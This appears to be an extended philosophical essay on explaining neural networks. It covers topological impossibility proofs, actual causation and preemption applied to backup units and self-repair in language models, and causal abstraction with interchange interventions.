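Olah's blog post *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) discusses a similar obstacle. A network has to sort points on a line into two classes. Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3, between the two parts of class B, which run from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. XOR has the same form, since the input sum that should give 1 lies between the two that should give 0.

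If every layer has one monotone unit, each layer applies a monotone function to a single number. A chain of monotone functions is itself monotone, so the network's output for 0 must lie between its outputs for −1 and 1, or equal one of them. To classify the points, we need a cut-off that separates the output for 0 from the outputs for −1 and 1. No such cut-off exists, however many layers the network has.

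With two units in a single layer, the problem becomes easy. One unit can switch on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2.

| Range of x | Class | On above −1/2 | On above 1/2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −2/3 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1/3 to 1/3 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2/3 to 1 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The small network's two hidden units divide the work in much the same way.

Olah's argument is topological, meaning that it concerns features of a shape that survive stretching and squeezing. He considers a disk of class A surrounded by a ring of class B, and a network whose layers apply tanh, a smooth monotone function. A layer with two units can stretch and squeeze the plane without tearing or folding it, in which case the ring still surrounds the disk and no straight line separates them. Otherwise, the layer flattens the plane, which mixes points from the two classes. The network therefore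 needs a layer with at least three units to separate the classes, regardless of its depth. A network that Olah trained without a third unit got stuck at about 80% accuracy.

### Kostić's schema

The philosopher Daniel Kostić has proposed a general test for topological explanations. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, applies it to Olah's classifier. According to Kostić, the fact that *a* is F topologically explains why *b* is G if and only if four conditions hold:

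1. *a* is F, where F is a topological property.
2. *b* is G, where G is an empirical property.
3. If *a* had been F′ instead of F, *b* would have been G′ instead of G.
4. That *a* is F answers the question of why *b* is G.

*a* and *b* are often the same thing. In Rabiza's application, both are the network, F is the property of having one hidden unit, and G is the property of failing to classify the data. For the third condition, Rabiza says that a network with two or more hidden units would have classified the data accurately. The fourth condition holds because the number of hidden units explains the failure.

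Rabiza's version of the third condition is too strong because a second unit makes success possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both units have weights of 0, the network gives the same output for every point, and training may also settle on weights that don't work. We could weaken the condition to say that a network with two units *could* have succeeded, but this compares what different architectures can do, while Kostić's schema requires a difference in what would have happened. Lange's account avoids the problem because the actual failure was inevitable, and the account requires only that.

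The network fails because it has only one unit per layer and uses only monotone functions. A single unit that computes |x| would separate the classes, since |x| is at most 1/3 in A and at least 2/3 in B, so the number of units alone does not explain the failure. Rabiza mentions monotone functions when describing the case but leaves them out when applying the schema.

Rabiza then suggests more generally that a network needs n + 1 hidden units to classify n-dimensional data of this kind. This is true of the disk and ring, but not of every arrangement. If one class lies entirely to the left of the other in a plane, a single unit can separate them. And n + 1 units are not always enough. If five intervals on a line alternate between A and B, the correct class changes four times along the line, but a single hidden layer of two threshold units can produce only two changes.

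### Linked rings

Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, give a more exact result about which arrangements cause difficulty. They consider two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space, each made of points from a different class. The rings' linking number counts how many times one winds through the other. Here it is 1 or −1, depending on the directions assigned to the rings. If a flat plane separates two rings, their linking number is 0. The linking number is always a whole number, so gradually deforming the rings can't change it unless they touch.

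Ren and Lim prove that a plain feedforward network with three units per layer and monotone functions can't separate the rings at any depth. They consider each operation in turn:

- A reversible linear step can stretch or rotate space, but it leaves the rings linked.
- A linear step that flattens space forces the linked rings to meet. Once they share a point, no later layer can tell which class that point came from.
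- A monotone function applied to each coordinate either makes the rings meet or leaves them linked. To see why, imagine sliding every point gradually from its old position to its new one. If the function is increasing, two points that start in a certain order along a coordinate stay in that order on the way, so the rings can't pass through each other. A decreasing function adds only a reflection.

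They prove the same for linked shapes in higher dimensions, as long as the network is no wider than the number of dimensions. The proof covers ReLU, which Olah's argument did not. ReLU can merge separate points, but a ReLU network within that width still can't unlink the rings. *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020) reports that ReLU networks simplify the shape of data much faster than networks with smooth S-shaped functions.

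The constraint doesn't apply if the network can fold space. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, can create a fold because x + 2 × ReLU(−x) equals |x|. So can attention, or a non-monotone activation function such as GELU, which dips slightly below 0 before it rises. With a fourth unit per layer, the network doesn't need a fold.

Ren and Lim tested this on 6,000 points from slightly thickened rings, training 720 networks with either ReLU or GELU. No ReLU network without skip connections classified more than 92.8% of the held-out points correctly. The best GELU networks reached 100% at depths from 5 to 12 layers, and ReLU networks with skip connections reached 100% at every depth tested, from 3 to 8 layers.

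The experiments also show that a suitable architecture doesn't guarantee success. GELU networks averaged only about 90% accuracy at moderate depths and 52.8% at 20 layers, barely better than guessing. The theorem explains why a ReLU network can't separate the complete rings, but not why the best ReLU score was 92.8% rather than 99%, or why the average fell to 50.3% at 20 layers. Ren and Lim attribute the drop at greater depths to the difficulty of training, so part of the explanation has to come from events during training.

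The theorem doesn't apply to most large language models, which use skip connections and attention. In a comment on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an article based on his post, Olah wrote that a decade of trying to understand networks through topology had not given him "that much traction". He has had more success looking in a network for directions that represent concepts and the circuits that connect them.

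### How well topological studies support their claims

Rabiza sees more promise in topology, partly because large networks may be too complex for anyone to take apart. Grimsley goes further in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that a deep network has so many connections that changing one unit in isolation is probably impossible. But researchers routinely do this with activation patching. Complexity can make causal explanation difficult, but it doesn't show that the right explanation is non-causal.

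Rabiza reviews studies that use topological methods to explain neural networks and asks whether they meet Kostić's third condition. The case is strongest for Olah's classifier, because the one-unit network's failure is mathematically necessary. The other studies rely on experiments, correlations or dependence that someone built into the system.

Some of the best experimental evidence comes from Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2019), who studied the first-layer filters of image-recognition networks, which are small grids of weights that respond to local patterns. The filters tended to form a loop in which each one detected an edge at a slightly different angle. Networks with a clearer loop were generally more accurate on new data. To test whether the loop mattered, Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained three otherwise identical networks on handwritten digits. The first had its first-layer filters fixed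 in an ideal loop, the second had fixed random filters, and the third learned its own. On photographs of house numbers, the network with the ideal loop was substantially more accurate than the other two.

Rabiza notes that this experiment shows the loop can improve performance, but not what happens after removing a loop that a network has already learned. The experiment may also have changed more than the topology. The filters in the ideal loop are edge detectors, so perhaps a varied set of edge detectors is useful whether or not it forms a loop. Even if the loop is responsible, changing a network's filters and measuring the effect is a standard way of finding a cause, so experiments like this can support a topological explanation but don't show that it is non-causal.

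Other studies found correlations. Stier and Granitzer (2019) generated 10,000 random network architectures, each with 50 to 500 nodes, and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. They measured each node's eccentricity, which is its shortest-path distance to the farthest node. Architectures whose nodes varied more in eccentricity tended to be more accurate. Rabiza finds it plausible that this variation explains the accuracy, because short paths make a network easier to train and long ones let it compute more complex things. However, the architectures also differed in size, and changing one property of a graph usually changes several others, so generating architectures at random doesn't isolate the effect of eccentricity.

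Corneanu and colleagues (2020) built a graph for each trained network, connecting units whose activations rose and fell together. From the number and persistence of holes in the graph, they predicted the network's accuracy on new images to within 4.6% to 8.45%, without using any test images. This could be very useful, but a feature can predict accuracy without causing it, and nobody has shown that changing the holes while keeping everything else the same would change the accuracy.

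GSNAc, a classifier that Üçer and colleagues (2022) tested on the nervous system of a worm, represents neurons as nodes in a graph and labels each new neuron by its similarity to those already in the graph. A large enough change in similarity changes the label, but this dependence is trivial because the designers wrote that rule into the classifier. The rule explains how the classifier works, but it doesn't show that a neuron with those connections had to belong to that class.

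Rabiza seems right to conclude that many of these accounts are only candidate explanations. Of all the cases Rabiza reviews, only Olah's has the mathematical necessity that Lange's account requires, and this is the more serious difficulty for a distinct, non-causal kind of explanation.

### Running the explanation backwards

Even when the outcome is mathematically necessary, the mathematics doesn't determine what explains what. Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that we can reverse each of Lange's examples. Suppose Marta did cross every bridge in some town exactly once. Euler's theorem then implies that either none or two of the town's land areas had an odd number of bridges. Her walk is good reason to believe the town had such a layout, but it doesn't explain the layout, which is due to whoever built the bridges.

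The same reversal applies to networks. If a plain network with monotone functions classifies Olah's data correctly, at least one layer must have more than one unit. But the layer has those units because an engineer put them there, not because the network succeeds. If the engineer tried several networks and kept only those that worked, success would help explain why the surviving network has such a layer, but this explanation would be causal.

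In 2018 Lange replied that in a genuine explanation, the empirical fact is part of what we understand the task or arrangement to be. The layout of the bridges is part of what it means to cross Königsberg's bridges, while Marta's success is not part of what it means for a town to have a certain layout. In *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations*, Povich responds that Lange leaves this idea obscure. The idea blocks the reversals only if we stipulate which facts count as part of the task, or if we accept that tasks have real essences.

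The direction of explanation is clearer for networks because we can intervene on them. Adding a unit changes what a network can learn, but correcting its outputs by hand doesn't add a unit, so the number of units explains the network's success or failure and not the reverse. This supports Craver and Povich's view that such explanations depend on facts about the world as well as on mathematics. It also means that Lange can't attribute all of the explanation's force to necessity.

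### Whether causal accounts can absorb these cases

Some philosophers conclude that these explanations are causal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Strevens holds that the mathematics in the Königsberg case only represents facts about causes. The layout of the bridges limits where a walker can go, and we can explain how the walk must end without tracing the walker's path. Several defenders of mechanistic explanation similarly treat topological explanations as abstract descriptions of mechanisms.

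This is plausible for the bridges, which physically guide people's movements. The encyclopedia questions whether it works for every impossibility, since the fact that 23 isn't divisible by 3 doesn't seem to describe a structure influencing a process. Networks are more like the bridges, because their units and connections do guide a process. But a complete description of the mechanism in one failed network, including its weights, explains only why *that* network failed, while the proof also covers every other set of weights the network might have had. A mechanist can add this fact to the description, but it concerns mechanisms that never existed, and it is needed to show that the failure was inevitable. Rabiza accepts that some cases mix causal and topological elements, and argues that they still count as topological when the topology provides the explanation.

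### A theory for causal and non-causal cases

Other philosophers try to cover both kinds of case with one theory. Alexander Reutlinger defends a counterfactual theory, on which every explanation answers what-if questions like Woodward's. Causal explanations answer them by citing causes, and non-causal ones by citing something else on which the outcome depends. Povich (2017), in *Model and World*, agrees that both kinds answer such questions, but objects that critics of causal accounts, including Reutlinger, have not said which counterfactuals are relevant. We can also ask, for instance, what a town's layout would have been if Marta's walk had succeeded. Povich therefore adds that an explanation must describe what the outcome really depends on, and he uses this requirement to handle the reversed examples too.

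Woodward also allows for non-causal explanations and, according to the encyclopedia, identifies two kinds. In the first, nobody could intervene on the factor that explains the outcome. For example, planets can have stable orbits in three dimensions but not in four or more, and nobody can change the number of dimensions of space. In the second, we can change the factor, but its connection to the outcome is mathematical. A city can build another bridge, but mathematics determines whether the new layout allows the walk. Olah's classifier is of the second kind, because an engineer can add a unit, and a theorem connects the number of units to what the network can do.

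However, this second test is too permissive when applied to networks. If we treat the small network as a set of equations, the connection between the weight of −2 and the output of 0 on (1,1) is just arithmetic, so it is mathematical too. Yet citing that weight seemed to be an ordinary causal explanation. The possibility of hardware faults doesn't distinguish the two cases. A faulty chip might misread the weight, but it might also let a single threshold unit get all four XOR inputs right, so both connections are necessary only if the hardware works properly.

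The impossibility proof is therefore distinctive more for how much it rules out than for its use of mathematics. With a different weight, the small network would have given a different output on (1,1), but a single threshold unit would have failed at XOR with any weights and after any training. No account of the events in one run can show that the failure was inevitable in Lange's sense. The failure is inevitable only while the architecture stays the same, however, and the engineer could have chosen two units instead of one.

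## When a backup hides what an output depended on

When a network has more units than its task needs, a spare unit may be ready to take over from one that is already working. Removing the working unit may then leave the output unchanged, which suggests that the unit made no difference, even though it produced the original output.

### Preemption

Philosophers call it preemption when one event produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. In an example from Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later if she hadn't thrown. The shattering therefore didn't depend on Suzy's throw, but her throw clearly caused it and Billy's didn't.

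Lewis also counts an event as a cause if a chain of dependences connects it to the outcome. This handles some cases, such as one where Billy puts his rock down when he sees Suzy throw. The shattering then depends on the flight of her rock, and the flight depends on her throw. But if both rocks are in the air, the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight, because Billy's is right behind it.

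Perhaps a later shattering would have been a different event, in which case the actual one did depend on Suzy's throw. Hall answers with a case he credits to Yablo. Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with an onboard computer, which will shatter the bottle at exactly the same time and in exactly the same way if Suzy's rock strays at all. Suzy's rock stays on course, so the Smart Rock never acts. Her throw makes no difference even to when the bottle shatters, but it is still the cause.

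### A spare unit in the small network

We can add a backup to the small XOR network by giving it a third hidden unit, b, and changing the output:

b = max(0, s − h1)

y = h1 + b − 2 × h2

In an ordinary run h1 equals s, so b is 0 and the four outputs are the same as before. If h1 falls below s, b makes up the difference. On the input (1,0), silencing units by forcing them to 0 has these effects:

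| Silenced | h1 | b | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h1 and b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the intact run, h1 supplied the 1 that reached the output, and b supplied nothing. But silencing either unit alone does not change the output, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

Whether the output depends on h1 also varies with the contrast. If we ask why the output was 1 rather than 2, it depends on h1, because raising h1 to 2 raises the output to 2. If we ask why the output was above 0 rather than at 0, it doesn't, because no change to h1 alone brings the output to 0. Lewis's chains don't help with the second contrast, because the only indirect route from h1 to the output runs through b, and the output would have been above 0 whatever value b took.

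### Production and dependence

Hall concludes that "cause" covers two different relations, counterfactual dependence and production. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, although the shattering didn't depend on it.

An effect can also depend on something that did not help produce it. Suppose Suzy flies a bombing mission while Billy, hundreds of miles away, shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no connected process runs from his shot to her bombs. Likewise, the small network's output on (1,0) depends on h2 staying at 0, although h2 contributes nothing to the total.

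Hall argues that the two relations obey different principles. Production is transitive, so whatever produces a producer of an effect also produces the effect. It connects cause and effect through an unbroken sequence of events, and it depends only on the laws of nature and the intrinsic properties of that sequence. If Billy had stayed at home, Suzy's rock would have followed almost the same path, and everyone would agree that it caused the shattering. Billy's rock flying behind it shouldn't change that. By the same reasoning, adding an idle unit to a network shouldn't stop h1 from being a cause, since h1 does what it did before.

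*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses another of Hall's examples to show that dependence is not transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survives because of ducking, and ducks because of the boulder, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Mueller expects such failures of transitivity to be common in neural networks, where many paths usually connect two units, so a chain of strong local effects doesn't guarantee an effect on the output.

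Some philosophers want a single concept of causation. Abrams, in *Antipluralism PSA Draft* (2021), holds that causation is production and that dependence is not a causal concept. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes one underlying causal reality that we talk about at two levels. Hall replies to the first view that dependence functions as a cause in explanations and decisions, and that only dependence can account for the effects of omissions, such as h2 staying at 0. He admits he has no positive argument for dividing the principles between exactly two relations.

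His distinction is useful for networks even if the metaphysics remains unsettled. On (1,0), the questions "Which unit supplied the output?" and "Which unit was necessary for it?" have different answers.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

In *Causes and Explanations*, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl try to capture cases like Suzy's using only structural equations and what-if questions. Their first version, from 2001, let us ask whether the bottle's shattering would have depended on Suzy's throw if Billy hadn't thrown. This freedom to imagine other circumstances needed restricting because it also admitted false causes. If A loads B's gun but B never fires, and C shoots a prisoner dead, the 2001 version makes A's loading of the gun a cause of the death. The definition was updated in 2005, and in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern adopted a simpler rule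 that lets us hold other factors fixed only at the values they actually had.

In this version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a model M with outside conditions u, if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The cause and the outcome both actually occurred.
- AC2: There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and another value x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If we change X while holding W at its actual values, the outcome doesn't occur.
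- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller set of variables meets the other two conditions.

Here ⊨ means "makes true", ← means "set to" and ¬ means "not". X can be one variable or several. If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary test of whether the outcome would have occurred without the cause.

In Suzy's case, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock did hit, and the bottle would still shatter without his throw, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

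The small network works the same way. Let φ be "the output is above 0", let X be h1, with an actual value of 1, and let W contain only b, whose actual value is 0. Then

[h1 ← 0, b ← 0] gives y = 0 + 0 − 2 × 0 = 0,

so h1 = 1 is an actual cause. The fact that b is 0 is not, because raising b leaves the output above 0. The definition therefore agrees with the trace of the run about which unit did the work.

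*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies this version of the definition to neural network predictions, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds a probabilistic method on it.

### Choosing variables and judging what is normal

The main objection is that the verdict depends on how we describe the system. If the model for Suzy and Billy has variables only for who throws and whether the bottle shatters, the two throws play the same role in it. We can single out Suzy's throw as the cause only after we add variables for whose rock hits.

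The small network is just as sensitive. For any h1 of 0 or more, h1 + max(0, s − h1) equals the larger of h1 and s, so we can leave out b and write

y = max(h1, s) − 2 × h2.

This equation gives the same output for every setting of s, h1 and h2, but it no longer contains b, so we can't hold b at 0. If we silence h1 and hold s at 1, the output is still 1, and holding h2 fixed doesn't change that. By Halpern's definition, h1 is no longer a cause, although the network hasn't changed.

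Halpern and Pearl accept that causal claims hold only relative to a model. They regard this as an advantage because the argument is then, as it should be, about which model represents the situation better. This is a good reply for the small network, where b is a separate unit and the model should include it. In a language model, it is much less clear whether the variables should be layers, attention heads, neurons or something else.

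Adding variables to a model can also produce causal claims that seem false. In a case that Halpern discusses, an engineer flips a switch and sends a train along the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Suppose the model has separate variables for "took the left track" and "took the right track". The train didn't take the left track, so we may hold that fixed when we consider what would have happened without the flip. The train would then take neither track and not arrive, so the flip counts as a cause of its arrival.

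Halpern blocks this result by appealing to normality, which he had added to the theory in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). A train that avoids the left track when the switch points to it is less normal than what actually happened, so we shouldn't consider that possibility. But the test that made h1 a cause kept b at 0 when b's equation required 1, which is equally odd. A rule strict enough to exclude the flip seems to exclude h1 as well. Someone who wants to count h1 but not the flip needs a further reason, perhaps that h1's value goes into the output while the switch only selects a route, which sounds much like production.

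People may also disagree about what is normal. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) notes experimental evidence that people's causal judgements are subjective even when they agree on the equations. Kistler's *Metaphysics of Causation* (2025) reviews the main theories, including those based on causal models, and finds that none completely reduces causation to something else.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

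In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a backup in a real language model, GPT-2 small. They studied how the model works out that John is handing the drink to Mary, and traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removed the information about who was who but kept the grammar. When they knocked out the name movers, other heads that did not normally copy the name began to do so.

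Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Normally, the model's logit (the raw score it converts into a probability) is 2.57 higher for the right name than for the wrong one. Removing all three name movers changes this margin by 0.28, or about 11%. Removing them together with the eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each head alone.

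Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a useless component. Suppose we add a useless unit, d = max(0, −s), to the small network, with the same output weight as b. Both b and d are 0 on all four inputs, and removing either leaves the output unchanged. Only silencing h1 reveals the difference, because b then rises to s while d stays at 0.

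Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them gone, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. When they instead removed sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups were specific to the name movers.

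In another experiment, they removed the name movers and kept the heads their method had selected fixed at the outputs those heads produced in the intact run. The margin then fell sharply. This is in effect Halpern's test with the backups as W, and it identifies the name movers as causes of the original answer.

### The Hydra effect and self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used activation patching on one layer at a time, across 1,209 factual prompts, and measured two effects. The *total effect* is the change in the model's score for its original answer when later layers can respond. The *direct effect* is the change in that score when all the other layers keep their original values. On (1,0), silencing h1 has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of 0.

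The total effect of removing a layer was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though the damage could have spread. Later layers compensated most for the loss of middle layers, restoring about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads resulted from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it.

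Some of the recovery came from later layers that were not backups. These layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when that answer lost support. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the layer that acted in the intact network or the layers that compensate for its loss, and they suggest that Halpern's work on actual causes may help. For a single intact run, his definition favours the layer that acted, though people can still disagree about the variables.

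Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text, using a million tokens for some of them. They measured self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect on the right token's score and the total effect of removing the head. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

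Some of this repair was a by-product of normalisation, a step that rescales the model's running total before the model produces the scores. Removing a head often shrinks the total, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% of the repair to this, though they stress that the figure is imprecise. They also observed the "backup" heads copying names in ordinary text when nobody had removed anything, so these heads are not just spares, as b is.

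### Backups or counterweights

Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating parts were already working against the removed part in the intact model, and that removing it releases them rather than switching on a backup.

To test this, they asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues moved their activations in steps towards the values they took on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later unit r helped the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

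E(λ) = own + γ × λ.

Here λ is 1 in the intact model and −1 when the core neurons have fully taken on the opposite values. "Own" is the part of r's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. A negative γ makes r a counterweight, which helps more as the core's signal weakens. If r were a backup that switched on at some point, its contribution would stay level until that point and then rise.

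Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well. Slopes tended to be steeper for units whose weights were better aligned with the core's output, so the capacity to compensate was at least partly visible in the structure before any intervention.

But a straight line alone does not rule out a dormant backup. On (1,0), b contributes nothing in the intact run, yet it rises along the line b = 1 − h1 as we lower h1 from 1 to 0. The better evidence for counterweights is that many of the units pushed against the right verdict in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at a single answer position, along with the GPT-2 circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern. Their claim to have found *the* explanation of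 self-repair therefore looks premature.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) distinguishes compensation in which other components contribute more to the answer from compensation in which suppression weakens. After ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from other components contributing more. The study also found compensation in a smaller model when some heads' weights were stored less precisely, so deleting components isn't the only way to trigger it.

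The same experimental result means different things under the two mechanisms. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later counterweight, responding to that head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head lowers the score by 0.3, which is the pair's net contribution. If a dormant backup instead replaces 0.7 of the lost score, the drop is also 0.3, but it understates the head's role because the head supplied the full 1 in the intact run.

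### What removal and tracing each miss

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear. This is a fine definition of necessity, but we can't use it to determine whether the component was idle when the behaviour occurred. For example, the name movers are unnecessary for most of the margin, but they do most of the copying in the intact model.

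Mueller says that single removals would find the working component and miss the backup. This is true when repair is incomplete, as it usually is in language models, but when repair is complete, as in the small network, single removals find neither. Mueller therefore recommends testing combinations, but GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work only because they already know which heads to remove first.

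Tracing has the opposite weakness. On (1,0), the connection from h1 to the output carries 1 and the one from b carries 0, so a trace correctly identifies h1 as the source of the output. But b is 0 in all four ordinary runs, so even a complete set of traces would give no reason to think it mattered. If h1 fails permanently, the network still gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, because b takes the value of s on every input. To explain why the network still computes XOR, we have to cite b, which contributed nothing to any output while the network was intact.

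## Explaining a network by the algorithm it carries out

After h1 fails, the small network with a backup unit still computes XOR, and in a sense it does so the same way as before. It adds the inputs and cancels the total when both are on, although a different unit now holds the sum. We can explain the network's behaviour by citing this algorithm, without saying which unit holds what. This is a structural explanation, because the algorithm is a lasting feature of how the network works.

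An explanation that cites an algorithm must cover the intermediate steps as well as the outputs, or it would be as empty as "it gave 1 because it computes XOR". A program that looked up the four answers in a stored table would give the same outputs as one that counted the 1s in its input, but the claim that it counts them would be false. It is harder to say what makes such a claim true of a network, because nobody has labelled any of its numbers as a count.

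### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues answer this with the theory of causal abstraction, which compares two causal models. The low-level model, L, is the network, with its activations as variables. The high-level model, H, is the algorithm, which usually has far fewer variables. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

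τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here Run(L_i) is the full set of values the network takes when we run it under intervention i. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then run the algorithm with it. The two results must be the same. Matching outputs is the special case in which we intervene only on the inputs.

A *constructive* abstraction is stricter. It assigns each variable of the algorithm a non-overlapping group of units and a rule for reading the variable's value from that group. Some units may belong to no group. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that receives two pairs of items and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. Two of its units compute max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1). These are equal only when x1 equals x2, so the two units together can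 represent the variable "the first pair matches", though neither could alone.

### Interchange interventions

Nobody can try every possible intervention on a large network, so researchers use interchange interventions, meaning activation patching carried out on the network and the algorithm in parallel.

The algorithm "count the inputs, then test for one" has one intermediate variable, C = x1 + x2, and outputs 1 if C is 1 and 0 otherwise. We might propose that the small network's two hidden units together hold C.

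| Input | h1 | h2 | Count | Do the inputs differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | no |

The test goes as follows:

1. Choose a base input and a source input, say (1,0) and (1,1).
2. Run the algorithm on the source, where C = 2. Then run it on the base with C set to 2. It outputs 0.
3. Run the network on the source and save h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Then run it on the base with these values in place of its own. It outputs 2 − 2 × 1 = 0.
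4. Check whether the two outputs agree, as they do here.
5. Repeat for other pairs of inputs.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs on which the outputs agree. The small network has 16 such pairs, and the outputs agree on all of them, so the score is 100%. If we had proposed that h1 holds the count by itself, we would have swapped only h1, and the score would have been 10 out of 16, or 62.5%. For example, moving h1 = 2 from the run on (1,1) into the run on (1,0) gives an output of 2, while the algorithm gives 0.

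The two units make up the whole hidden layer, so swapping both must produce the source's output, whatever the layer represents. The perfect score therefore shows only that the layer has distinct states for the three counts.

Swapping the units one at a time is a harder test. The algorithm "or, but not and" has two intermediate variables: whether at least one input is on, and whether both are. It outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Suppose we read "h1 is above 0" as "at least one", "h2 is above 0" as "both", and "y is above 0" as an output of 1. The network's output then matches the algorithm's under every swap, including swaps of a single unit. The outputs would not always match if we required y to be exactly 0 or 1, so whether the network passes the test depends partly on how we read its output.

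Other algorithms don't match the network however we interpret its hidden units. "The first input is on without the second, or the second is on without the first" also gives the XOR outputs, but it needs an intermediate variable that is true on (1,0) and false on (0,1), and the hidden units take the same values on both inputs. Causal abstraction can therefore rule out an algorithm that gets every output right.

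### Rivals or levels

The algorithm "test whether the inputs differ" also fits the hidden units. Its intermediate variable, D, is 1 when the count is 1, and 0 when the count is 0 or 2. This algorithm also scores 100%, which might suggest that the network has two rival explanations.

But D is C with two of its values merged, and this merging meets the definition of causal abstraction. In the same way, "count, then test" is a coarser version of "or, but not and", because its count is how many of that algorithm's two conditions hold. So these are three descriptions of one mechanism at different levels of detail.

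They are not equally informative. D always equals the output, so any network that computes XOR passes the test for it, and the algorithm adds almost nothing to a description of the outputs. The count adds more. A single hidden unit that computes 1 − |s − 1| also produces XOR, but its activation is 0 on both (0,0) and (1,1), so we can't read the count from it. (We could still read the count from the sum s, if we treated s as a variable of its own.)

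Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, counting and comparing are different, as the single-unit network shows. Sun and Toneva built a test from this principle that compares networks' internal activations without requiring a statement of the algorithm. They applied it to networks that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, using four algorithms that sort the numbers and two that count them. The similarity score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, which suggests that differences between algorithms can be a matter of degree.

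### The case for computational explanation

Psychologists often explain behaviour by computations they can't observe. If a child can tell that two diamonds are alike in the way two smiling faces are, we might say that she compares the members of each pair and then compares the results. Geiger and colleagues argue that causal abstraction makes this kind of claim precise. They share Woodward's view that an explanation answers what-if questions. An algorithm that is an abstraction of a system does this, because whatever follows from intervening on the algorithm also holds of the system.

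The theory also helps determine what an internal state represents. Suppose a state of the child's brain plays the role of the variable "the faces match". It carries information about the faces, which the child uses to answer. The state can also be wrong, and then it helps explain a wrong answer.

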